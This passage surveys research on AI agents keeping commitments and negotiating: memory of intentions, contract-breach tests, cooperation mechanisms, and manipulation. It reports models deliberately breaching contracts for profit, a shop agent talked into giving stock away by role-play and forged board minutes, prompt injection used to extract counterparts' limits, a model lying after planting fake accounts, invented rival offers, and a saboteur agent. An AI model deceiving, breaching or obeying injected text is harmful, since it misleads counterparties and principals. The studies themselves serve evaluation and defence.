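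In one test, an agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. The memory system PRO-MEMORY waited through several related events and deleted its record of the intention when a cancellation arrived. Two other memory systems found the intention relevant and proposed the call too early, and one proposed it again after the cancellation.

PRO-MEMORY raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the simulated week from 52% to 76%. The version that scored 76% also learned from feedback on earlier days, but GPT-4o improved from 48% to 70% without such feedback. A competing system that decides when to remind the agent raised Claude's score to 73%, so most of the gain does not require PRO-MEMORY's design.

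Storing the intentions was not the main source of the improvement. When Bei and colleagues discarded all pending intentions after each event, the scores of two Claude models fell by only about 2 points. Replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered the score of the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by more than 8 points. This fits the evidence that agents often have the information but struggle to judge when to use it.

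PRO-MEMORY's rules are close to Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal, but it closes a one-time intention as soon as the agent takes the planned action, while their agent would wait until it believed the goal had been achieved. Closing the intention early prevents the agent from repeating itself, but a promise to deliver a machine would disappear from the record once the agent had booked a courier, even if the courier never came.

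## Contracts, enforcement and reputation

An agent can keep track of all its promises and still break them when it gains by doing so. The temptation is strongest when one side has to act first. Suppose the buyer pays 85 for the machine today and the seller has agreed to ship it next week. Once the money has arrived, the seller gains 85 by keeping the machine and only 15 by shipping it. The seller could also demand another 10 before shipping, and a buyer who cannot recover the 85 would do better to pay, ending up with a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 85. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one side bears a cost first and then depends on the other for the return. A buyer who expects this won't pay at all, and both lose a deal worth 15 to each of them.

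Paying in instalments reduces the amount at risk, but one party still acts last. If the buyer owes a final 10 after the machine has arrived, the seller has nothing left to withhold.

The prospect of future deals can deter a breach. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, derive how much the future has to matter. Let R be a party's gain per deal when both sides comply, T its gain from breaking one deal, and P its gain per deal once trust has gone. If each future deal counts δ times as much as the one before it, complying is the better choice when

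δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The threshold for the seller who has already received 85 is (85 − 15) / (85 − 0), or about 0.82. If δ is just the chance of another deal, the seller should ship when that chance is at least 82%. For a buyer who is tempted only to withhold the last 10, the threshold is 0.4. These thresholds assume that the other side always detects a breach and never cooperates again after one.

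### A catering contract without a court

Sajja and colleagues built a test called ContractSim, in which one agent plays a customer who wants regular catering and the other plays the caterer. They negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds and must agree on the price of each dish, the quantities for five deliveries and the amounts of six payments. Payments and deliveries then alternate over 11 weeks, starting and ending with a payment. Nothing outside the contract forces either agent to keep it. During those weeks the agents cannot talk or renegotiate, and the customer cannot get a refund.

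The caterer makes pizza, pasta and soup from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. In the most uncertain settings, ingredient prices change at random, the caterer may receive as little as half of an order but still pays for all of it, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the caterer knows about these risks.

Three reference players, all computer programs, provide the standard of comparison:

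- The rational complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract with a probability of at least 95%, where that is possible.
- The rational exploiter does whatever pays best against a complier. In this test, it never pays or never delivers.
- The rational conditional complier keeps the contract until the other side breaches it, then stops paying or delivering.

Sajja and colleagues value a contract by what each side would expect to earn if two conditional compliers carried it out, so they can judge the negotiation without assuming anything about whether the models would comply. They tested how the models carried out contracts separately, using ready-made ones. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with high reasoning effort.

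### Contracts that were bad from the start

The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but the contracts did not always benefit both sides. In the four settings with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings of customer and caterer produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Under high uncertainty, seven of the nine pairings did so when the customer valued the food highly, and only three did when the customer valued it less.

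The caterer's margin was thin in that last setting. The customer valued a pizza at $12, and the ingredients cost $4 with no uncertainty and $6 on average with high uncertainty. Under high uncertainty, a caterer that ordered twice what it needed, to be sure that enough arrived, paid $12. It could use leftovers in later dishes if they did not spoil, but it could still lose money at a price that looked profitable.

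Beneficial contracts did exist, since a simple program found some without seeing the other side's private information. It started with an ambitious target and lowered it as the deadline approached. Sajja and colleagues conclude that the models did worse than this program. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because they ran it with many different targets and kept the best results, while each point for the models is an average of three contracts.

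Depending on the model, caterers also passed up a workable offer and then ended up with worse terms in 14% to 32% of negotiations, and customers did so in 0% to 28%.

None of the contracts contained an optional clause for a failed delivery. The caterer could have asked for the right to substitute one dish for another, make up a shortfall the following week, or accept a deduction from the next payment. The caterer's prompt listed every risk and its probability, so the main obstacle cannot be unforeseen events, which leave gaps in the incomplete contracts that economists have long studied. When Sajja and colleagues suggested contingency clauses in the prompt, the agents added them, but the contracts became hardly any easier to keep. Working out which clause would help, and what it is worth, requires planning under uncertainty, so this failure looks more like a general reasoning limit.

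### Contracts that agents chose to break

For the performance test, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts and paired each model with the reference players. Against a conditional complier, which would have kept its side of the contract, the models breached without provocation in 16% to 90% of games. Gemini had the lowest rate when playing the caterer, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest when playing the customer. The table shows the caterers' results, and its last column excludes any gains they made in periods when they were in breach.

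| Caterer | Games with an unprovoked breach | Average profit | Profit without gains from breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 | $41.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.70 | $44.90 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.70 | $39.50 |
| Conditional complier | 2.8% | $49.00 | $49.00 |

Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than the conditional complier only because they broke contracts. Gemini broke the fewest of the three and earned the least.

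As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until all the food had arrived, then withheld the final payment, when the caterer could no longer retaliate. Before any breach by the caterer, it complied on 83% of its turns, consistent with making five of six payments. It finished with an average of $366 in food and unspent budget, compared with $344 for the conditional complier.

Withholding the last payment was the correct choice under the prompt, which told the agents to maximise their own utility. A stronger model would have no reason to behave differently under the same instructions, which makes this a classical commitment problem. Sajja and colleagues also consider whether a caterer who foresaw the breach would refuse to sign. The risk of refusal would deter a customer from planning never to pay, but not from planning a small breach at the end. If the buyer of the machine pays 75 of the agreed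 85, the seller, who needed at least 70, is still better off than with no deal.

A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, assisted by a language model, classified 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of caterers' breaches. The caterers' share was lower because they can also breach a contract by running out of ingredients.

Some of the deliberate breaches followed from the payment schedule. In one test contract, the customer pays $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6 for five identical deliveries. Before the fourth delivery, the caterer can expect only $7 more, but the ingredients cost at least $16. Unless it already has enough ingredients in stock, it saves money by stopping. Claude reasoned this way in a published example, delivering until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. A schedule that paid for each delivery soon after it arrived would have reduced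 the gain from stopping. The measure of a contract's value doesn't reflect this fault because it is calculated as if both sides comply.

Sajja and colleagues argue that the contracts were not simply too hard to keep, because the breach rate stayed about the same when the chance of being able to fulfil a contract rose from 55% to 95%. However, the main games all used the same random seed, and the conditional complier broke only 2.8% of its contracts as caterer, so bad luck may have prevented fulfilment less often than those percentages imply. The low breach rate also suggests that a willing and competent caterer could have kept nearly all of its contracts.

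The models were better at protecting themselves. When customers never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol bought no ingredients and lost nothing, while Claude lost an average of $19.60 before it gave up.

### What a sentence in the prompt can do

Sajja and colleagues then added instructions to the performance prompt. In one, they told the agent to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same party if it breached this one. With these instructions, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

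The agents also earned less. Customers' earnings fell toward those of the conditional complier, as one would expect if their advantage had come from unpaid bills. Caterers' earnings fell well below the conditional complier's. Honesty alone cannot explain the caterers' loss, because the conditional complier kept its contracts and still made $49. Once the caterers were mostly willing to comply, they evidently managed their purchases poorly, perhaps by buying too much to be safe. Their earlier breaches had partly hidden this planning weakness.

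The prompt mentioned future contracts, but each game consisted of a single contract. The result therefore shows that the models respond when told about an incentive, but not that they would honor their contracts throughout a long business relationship. An instruction also protects the counterpart only if the agent's principal includes it, and a principal who profits from breaches has little reason to.

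### Promises, code and a judging model

Another approach is to remove the agents' choice about whether to keep an agreement when it comes due. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CT-Bench, which adapts a research game called Colored Trails. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 tiles from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of the same color. Each player starts with 14 chips of its own color and two green ones for the green goal tile. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so two players who both take it earn 140 points in total.

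In the main version of the game, players cannot swap chips directly. They promise to pay for a certain number of each other's moves, and each can refuse when the move comes. This recreates the hold-up problem, because one player may receive help early and owe it later. Wyse and colleagues let the players add one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

- In a coded tile contract, the players agree who will pay for which tiles. A judging model, Qwen3-235B, turns their agreement into a structured list, and both have to accept it. Software then transfers the chips automatically.
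- In a natural-language tile contract, the players negotiate over the same terms, but the system keeps only their conversation. The judging model rereads it at every move and decides whether the contract covers that move.
- In a coded points contract, each player can promise up to 20 of its points to the other if it reaches the goal. Software transfers them at the end.

Six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. Their prompts included an instruction to be selfish and showed each player's best route.

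| Agreement | Both players finished | Share of maximum joint score | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 60% | 77% | 32% |
| Coded tile contract | 79% | 89% | 29% |
| Natural-language tile contract | 57% | 75% | 33% |
| Coded points contract | 62% | 78% | 30% |

The last column covers only the non-binding promises that players made alongside any contract. That rate barely changed, so the coded tile contract did not make the models more reliable. It helped because software handled some moves that would otherwise have depended on a promise, and players made 38% fewer non-binding arrangements than they did without a contract.

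The natural-language tile contract did worst on boards where both players needed help. Both finished in 46% of those games, compared with 79% under the coded tile contract and 61% with promises alone. Both tile contracts covered about 2.6 moves per game, but each player needed two chips from the other, so players usually had to arrange further help. Under the natural-language contract, they accepted only 0.7 further arrangements per game, half as many as under the coded one. When they declined, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% under the coded contract. They seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as sufficient.

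These results do not show that code enforces contracts better than a judge, because the two versions also differed in what players could consult. Players with a coded contract had a clear list of covered tiles, while the others had a long conversation. Giving both groups the same list and varying only the enforcer would show which difference mattered.

Enforcement made the biggest difference when one partner was unreliable. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-30B on boards where both needed help. When the models could only make promises and Qwen moved first, Qwen used GPT-4.1's help to finish and then stopped cooperating. It kept 6 of its 102 commitments and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With the coded tile contract, which software enforced, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. Qwen also gained from the contract because GPT-4.1 could help it without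 losing the game.

### A board where only one player needs help

On half of the boards, Red could finish alone but Blue could not. In one published negotiation on such a board, two copies of GPT-4.1 discussed a points contract when Blue needed one red chip. The table gives the scores if both players have a six-move route and Red needs no help to complete its route.

| Arrangement | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
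| No help | 70 | 0 |
| Red pays for one of Blue's tiles | 65 | 75 |
| Each pays for one of the other's tiles | 70 | 70 |
| Red pays for one tile, and Blue gives 5 points | 70 | 70 |
| Red pays for one tile, and Blue gives 18 points | 83 | 57 |

If Red has only promised to help, it can save 5 points by refusing when Blue reaches the red tile, which may leave Blue stranded. A points contract changes Red's incentive, because Red would still save 5 points by refusing but would lose whatever points Blue has agreed to give it.

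Red opened by asking for 20 points, the most the rules allowed Blue to pay. Blue offered 5, which would only have repaid Red for the chip. They settled on 18, so Red would gain 13 from the deal and Blue 57. Red's share of the 70 points added by Blue's finishing was small mainly because the payment cap limited Red's gain to 15. Blue's bargaining lowered that gain by only 2 more points.

The same arithmetic may explain why coded tile contracts mostly helped Blue, the weaker player. On these boards they raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. In 49% of cases the two sides agreed to pay for equal numbers of tiles, which leaves Red no better off than playing alone. To gain, Red would have had to ask for two tiles in return for one. Both players beat their solo scores in only 6% of games with a coded tile contract, 10% with a points contract and none with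 promises alone.

### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

Contracts are only one way to give self-interested agents a reason to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four such methods in *CoopEval* by adding each to the same games. They used six model versions, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, and told each agent to maximise its own points.

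In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The four mechanisms change this game as follows:

- Repetition has the same two players meet again and see each other's recent moves. By the formula from Sajja and colleagues, cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues set it at 0.8.
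- Reputation gives each player a new partner every round, along with that partner's recent history. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved toward others.
- Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. A suitable mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone.
- Contracts attach payments to actions. If any player who defects must pay the other 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does.

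The agents themselves proposed the terms for mediation and contracts, then voted on them. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it, and payments were then automatic.

The other games were a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates.

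| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
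| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts scored higher than mediation overall, almost entirely because of the public goods game. The two mechanisms scored about the same in the three two-player games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. The public goods game has three players, so there are more chances for one of them to spoil the arrangement by not delegating.

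Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism they study can support full cooperation among rational players, though the proof for the simpler form of reputation uses a weaker notion of equilibrium. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, so the theory does not predict which outcome the models will reach.

Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and more information made it less effective. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that histories are hard to interpret. A past defection may mean that a partner cheats or that it was punishing a cheat, and the agents had no shared rule for telling these apart. A marketplace that turned each history into a simple trust score might do better. Tewolde stresses that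 the study tested particular versions of each mechanism, so another version of reputation could rank higher.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a market in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Without repetition, mediation or contracts, the average score fell to 0.021 because the few cooperative agents lost users. With any one of these mechanisms, it rose to at least 0.99. No model learned during the simulation, and the score rose because weaker cooperators such as GPT-4o lost most of their users. This suggests that competition can favor agents that cooperate where payments are enforceable.

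The high score for contracts is consistent with the frequent breaches in the catering test because only CoopEval enforced payment. An agent that defected in CoopEval could not avoid paying the agreed compensation, while the caterer's customer could keep the money.

### Vague terms, mistaken judges and unequal power

Software can transfer a chip or release a payment, but it cannot determine whether a machine is in "good working order" unless someone defines the phrase and supplies the evidence. Contracts in natural language can include such terms, but the experiments hardly tested them. Sajja and colleagues told their negotiators to state every price, quantity and payment. They used Gemini 3.6 Flash to translate the contracts into a form their programs could evaluate, and the model recognised only four kinds of additional clause. It translated all 159 final contracts correctly, but these contracts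 were so explicit that they needed little interpretation.

The judge in CT-Bench also had an easy task, since it only had to decide whether a conversation covered a particular tile. Wyse and colleagues found three errors among 1,155 moves that the judge had approved under a contract. In one, it allowed a move to a tile that the contract didn't cover but that was next to two it did. At that rate, a contract that needed 100 such rulings would have about a 23% chance of at least one error, if the errors were independent. The check included only approved moves, so it did not measure how often the judge refused a move that the contract covered, which could leave a player stranded with no points.

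Code applies a structured contract consistently, including its drafting errors. In another published negotiation, GPT-4.1 first offered to supply a red chip for a blue tile, where the chip would have been useless, but its partner noticed the mistake. If both players had accepted the offer, the software could not have determined what they meant.

Enforcement also makes an unequal deal binding. On boards where only Blue needed help, GPT-4.1 playing Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, but only 5.1 when they could not. Red extracted more when it could see how much Blue depended on it. In CoopEval's public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation. The margins of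 error are large, but one party can clearly lose from a contract even when the average score is high.

A contract can also harm people outside it. In the traveler's dilemma, the two sellers "cooperate" by keeping their prices high, so a contract that scores well in this game would be a price-fixing agreement in a real market. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support such collusion. A marketplace that enforces its agents' agreements would therefore need rules about which ones to refuse.

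## Manipulation and deception in negotiation

A negotiator can win an unequal deal by lying, but not every false statement counts as cheating, because bargaining has never required complete candor.

Suppose the seller of the machine would take 70 but wants 90. It might truthfully point out that the machine has a new motor. This is ordinary persuasion, which gives the buyer a reason to judge for itself. The seller might also bluff, which means lying about its own limits or intentions, by saying that it could never go below 90. Negotiators generally tolerate bluffs, as well as silence about a limit, because each side expects them. The seller might go further and invent a rival buyer who has offered 95. This is a false statement of fact, and in many places it can amount to fraud.

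Deception is any attempt to create a false belief, including bluffing and inventing a rival. Manipulation is steering someone's choice by getting around their judgment, for example through false urgency, a made-up authority or, with a language model, prompt injection. Manipulation often involves deception, but a customer can also manipulate a weary shopkeeper without lying, by repeating a request until the shopkeeper gives in.

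Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than is customary in bargaining. According to Semafor, Anthropic wrote in Claude's constitution that the model should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". An agent that followed this rule could refuse to reveal the worst deal it would accept, but it could not lie about it.

### A shop that gave away its stock

In November 2025, an agent called Claudius began running a snack shop in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic devised the experiment and the startup Andon Labs set up the shop. The agent's instructions were to make a profit, and it ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Joanna Stern of the Journal stocked the shelves and wrote an account of the experiment, which To Vima reprinted.

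The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed its rules while only a few people could message it. Then the Journal let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced a one-day free-for-all. Another accused it of breaking a nonexistent company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

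The second version ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and answered to another agent, which acted as chief executive. For a while, it refused discounts and special requests. Then a journalist produced forged company papers, including board minutes suspending the chief executive's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news on to the chief executive, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

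Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals and limits because its context window, the text it can take into account at once, had filled up. This would be a general reasoning limit. Trials of the project in Anthropic's own offices point to another cause. Anthropic reports that its updated shopkeeper became much better at honest business, but that the same "eagerness to please" still made it a target for staff who set out to trick it. The agent may also have believed the forged papers.

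Tests on copies of the agent could separate these causes. An experimenter could show the papers to a copy that has no decision to make and ask how likely they are to be genuine. A high estimate would suggest that the agent failed to detect the forgery. If the copy called them probable fakes but still cut its prices when running the shop, it would have a belief-action gap. In another test, equally persistent customers could ask for free goods without a false story. If they got as much as the customers who lied, the deception made no difference and a habit of accommodation would explain the loss. Repeating the trick on a fresh copy with a short history would test the context-window explanation.

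None of these comparisons exists for the newsroom shop, and its customers were trying to break it for fun. A minimum price written in ordinary code would have prevented the giveaway, whatever the cause.

There is little evidence on newer shopkeeper agents. Fortune (2026) reports that about 25 of its journalists tested a similar agent from Andon Labs, and it refused to supply edible insects, firearms or marijuana. Those requests are obviously suspicious, so refusing them is easier than spotting a forged document.

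### Planted text in a simulated market

Controlled tests can try the same trick on different models. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay for one of their proposals. A customer gains the value of the order minus its price if the purchase meets every requirement, and loses the price otherwise. For example, a customer who values a meal with live music at $20 gains $11 by paying $9 for it, but loses the $9 if the restaurant has no music.

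To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues had businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or mild or strong prompt injections to their descriptions. None of these had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, though strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or reviews.

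Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted the forged board minutes in the newsroom. The journalists there could keep changing their story until one worked, while the restaurant's text was fixed in advance. The newsroom version also had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic gives its customers. Resistance to a single planted message is therefore weak evidence that an agent can withstand weeks of attempts. Payments also don't show whether a resistant agent recognised the trick or just chose on price.

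A business could also exploit these agents without lying, by replying faster than its competitors. The agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. This did not harm the customer if the proposals were equivalent, which is possible because the three businesses were identical in a related test of listing order.

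Accepting early offers probably reduces customers' gains in a varied market. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers from them. This looks like a failure to compare options, so better lie detection would not fix it.

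### Extracted secrets and friendly bargaining

Manipulation can also target information. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, including some over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make counterparts reveal what they would accept, then pressed any counterpart that offered less to reconsider. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh attributes this vulnerability to developers designing language models to follow instructions. On that account, the counterparts answered because they treated a rival's message as a command, which is closer to a trained habit than to a mistaken belief about the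 rival.

The counterparts rated their experience afterwards, and this agent ranked in the bottom 12%. They evidently disliked something about the exchange, but perhaps only the hard bargaining. Researchers could find out whether a counterpart recognised the problem in time by pausing the negotiation just after the injected request and asking the counterpart whether it should answer.

The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations did not use this trick. Its prompt told it to consider its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining, and to keep this reasoning hidden. Its counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings in the competition. Hiding one's analysis is normal in bargaining, so the result suggests an agent can do very well without breaking any of its conventions.

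Friendliness, another permitted tactic, helped mainly by making agents more likely to reach a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt for warmth and dominance from 0 to 100. Warmer agents reached more deals and did better overall, but they earned fewer points than colder agents in the deals they completed. Dominant agents claimed more in completed deals, but their longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal. Since people chose how warm to make their agents, other features of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Warm agents may also have closed difficult deals that colder ones lost, which would lower their average points per deal.

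In negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth did not lead to better terms. This gives little support to the suggestion that friendly messages made agents in TERMS-Bench concede too much.

### Concession curves and invented alternatives

Some sellers reveal their lowest acceptable price even when nobody tries to manipulate them. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), copies of the same model negotiated over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. With three of the four models, sellers often disclosed their minimum early, against their instructions. A test of manipulation therefore needs a control group without manipulation, since sellers may disclose their minimum anyway.

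Shah and colleagues compared these negotiations with earlier ones between people, by fitting a curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c).

Here y is the offer in round x, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The constant d is the center of the offers, b is half the distance they can cover, a sets how quickly they move, and c sets when. If a seller's curve, in thousands of dollars, is 232 + 5 tanh(3 − x), the first five offers are 236.8, 235.8, 232, 228.2 and 227.2. The seller concedes little at first, more in the middle rounds, and little again at the end.

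The curve bends most sharply at two points that are 1.32/|a| rounds apart, and most of the movement falls between them. For a negotiation of T rounds, the rigidity index is

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a|T),

which is about 0.74 for this seller. A value near 1 indicates a short burst of concessions, and a value near 0 indicates gradual movement.

The median sale price was $230,000 for people, which was the middle of the range. It was $225,000 for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano, so buyers took most or all of the surplus in the models' negotiations. The models also responded poorly when the prompt gave one side more bargaining power. As a buyer in a strong position, o4-mini conceded faster than in any other scenario.

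The index is less informative than the prices. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72, while buyers running on GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.008, which Shah and colleagues interpret as excessive compliance. But those buyers' offers centered on $225,000, and they typically bought at that price, the best possible for them. Their curve was probably almost flat, and because the index doesn't include b, a flat curve can score the same as steady concession. Fitting four parameters to about five rounds can also produce large errors. In the published prompts for the tests of bargaining power, the buyer's target price is $225,000, so a buyer that opened there may only have been following instructions.

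The negotiators sometimes invented outside options, a tactic that made up 7% of o4-mini's strategies, 5% of GPT-4.1 nano's and 3% of people's. GPT-4.1 labeled the strategies, and human reviewers agreed with its labels only moderately, so labeling errors could explain the differences.

The models made things up more often when the prompt left out details about the house and neighboring sales, so they may have been filling gaps in a story, as Claude may have done in Anthropic's office market when it claimed to be moving house. Asking the same model in a separate chat whether it has another offer would help show whether it knew its claim was false (if it answers no) or had misread its own situation (if it answers yes).

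No published test seems to measure how often 2026 models invent outside options. Many recent models announce their next move and then make a different one, but that is different from lying about an existing fact. Semafor describes a case of such lying outside bargaining. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos set up fake accounts to urge a developer to add malicious code to a project, then told people it had made an innocent mistake. The incident shows that a rule against lying does not guarantee honesty, but it does not show how often models lie in negotiations.

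### A saboteur among five negotiators

Repeated dealings should make a dishonest party easier to identify. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TASMAN, in which five agents negotiate five issues in a project, choosing among four options for each. One agent's secret goal is to make the talks fail, and it tries to make its obstruction look like principled bargaining.

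The agents take turns proposing a complete package, and the others vote. A package passes if at least four of the five accept, counting the proposer. Each game lasts up to 15 rounds, and the same parties play 20 games with different preferences. Every game has at least seven packages that meet all four honest parties' minimum terms. The saboteur cannot block such a package alone, but it can if one honest party also refuses.

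After each game, every agent rates the others from the public record. These private trust scores, which start at 0.5, are the only information that negotiators carry into the next game. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways to calculate them:

- In the beta reputation system, the model counts positive events, such as accepting an offer that meets one's stated conditions, and negative ones, such as raising a new objection once the old one has gone. Code does the rest.
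- With the rubric, the model calculates five measures of obstruction, including how often a party casts a decisive rejection and how often its votes contradict its stated priorities. It then chooses weights for them.
- In the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria. In practice, it gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and almost none to obstruction.

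In the beta system, each game adds one unit of evidence, which the code divides between positive and negative according to the counts. It multiplies older evidence by 0.9. If p and n are the resulting totals, then

trust = (p + 1) / (p + n + 2).

Three positive events and one negative in the first game give p = 0.75 and n = 0.25, so trust rises to 0.58. If the next game brings only negative events, p falls to 0.675, n rises to 1.225 and trust drops to 0.43. The other two methods add 70% of the old score to 30% of a new rating. A rating of 0.2 after the first game would lower trust from 0.5 to 0.41.

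The main tests used reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. An agent counted as detecting the saboteur if it trusted that party less than each of the three honest ones, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. In the main setting, agents detected the saboteur in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. The free-form method worked best for Gemini, with about 98% detection overall, and the rubric worked best for Grok, with about 96%. The beta system stayed above 89% for both models. A low score shows only that an agent found this party the least trustworthy, not that it suspected sabotage.

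### Trust that agents leave unused

Detection alone did little to improve the negotiations. Some agents received only their scores and a definition of trust, while others also received advice on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement with the free-form scores. The hard bargainers were prompted to hold out for more than their minimum, while the other honest parties were more willing to settle. The two settings also had different preferences, so figures are comparable only within a column.

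| Trust information | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Scores | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Scores and advice | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| Random scores and advice | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, and advice | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |

Scores without advice did not significantly raise agreement under any method. Advice helped Grok in particular, and real scores worked better than random or fixed ones, so part of the benefit came from the information about which agents to distrust.

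Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores under the best possible instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every instruction, but the gain from any better instruction is a minimum for the gap. They therefore gave the scores that Grok had formed without advice to Grok agents that had advice. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0% for the beta system, from 37.0% to 65.0% for the rubric and from 45.0% to 61.5% for the free-form method. With two hard bargainers, the gains were 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

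Only part of that improvement came from knowledge about the saboteur that agents had but weren't using. With every score fixed at 0.5, agents with advice still reached agreement 49.0% of the time, 13.5 points more than agents that had only their beta scores. The remaining 17 points of the beta system's gain depended on the information in the scores.

Agents used trust more readily when proposing than when voting. Without scores, at most 13% of the proposals the researchers classified were designed to pass without the saboteur's vote. The share rose to 19–37% with scores and 41–52% with advice.

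The agents then voted down many of these proposals. With two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's included a package that every honest party could have accepted but that one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive. In the last round of one game, a Gemini agent reasoned that the saboteur would refuse and that the package would fail however the agent itself voted. The saboteur could not block the package alone, and it failed because the agent also rejected it.

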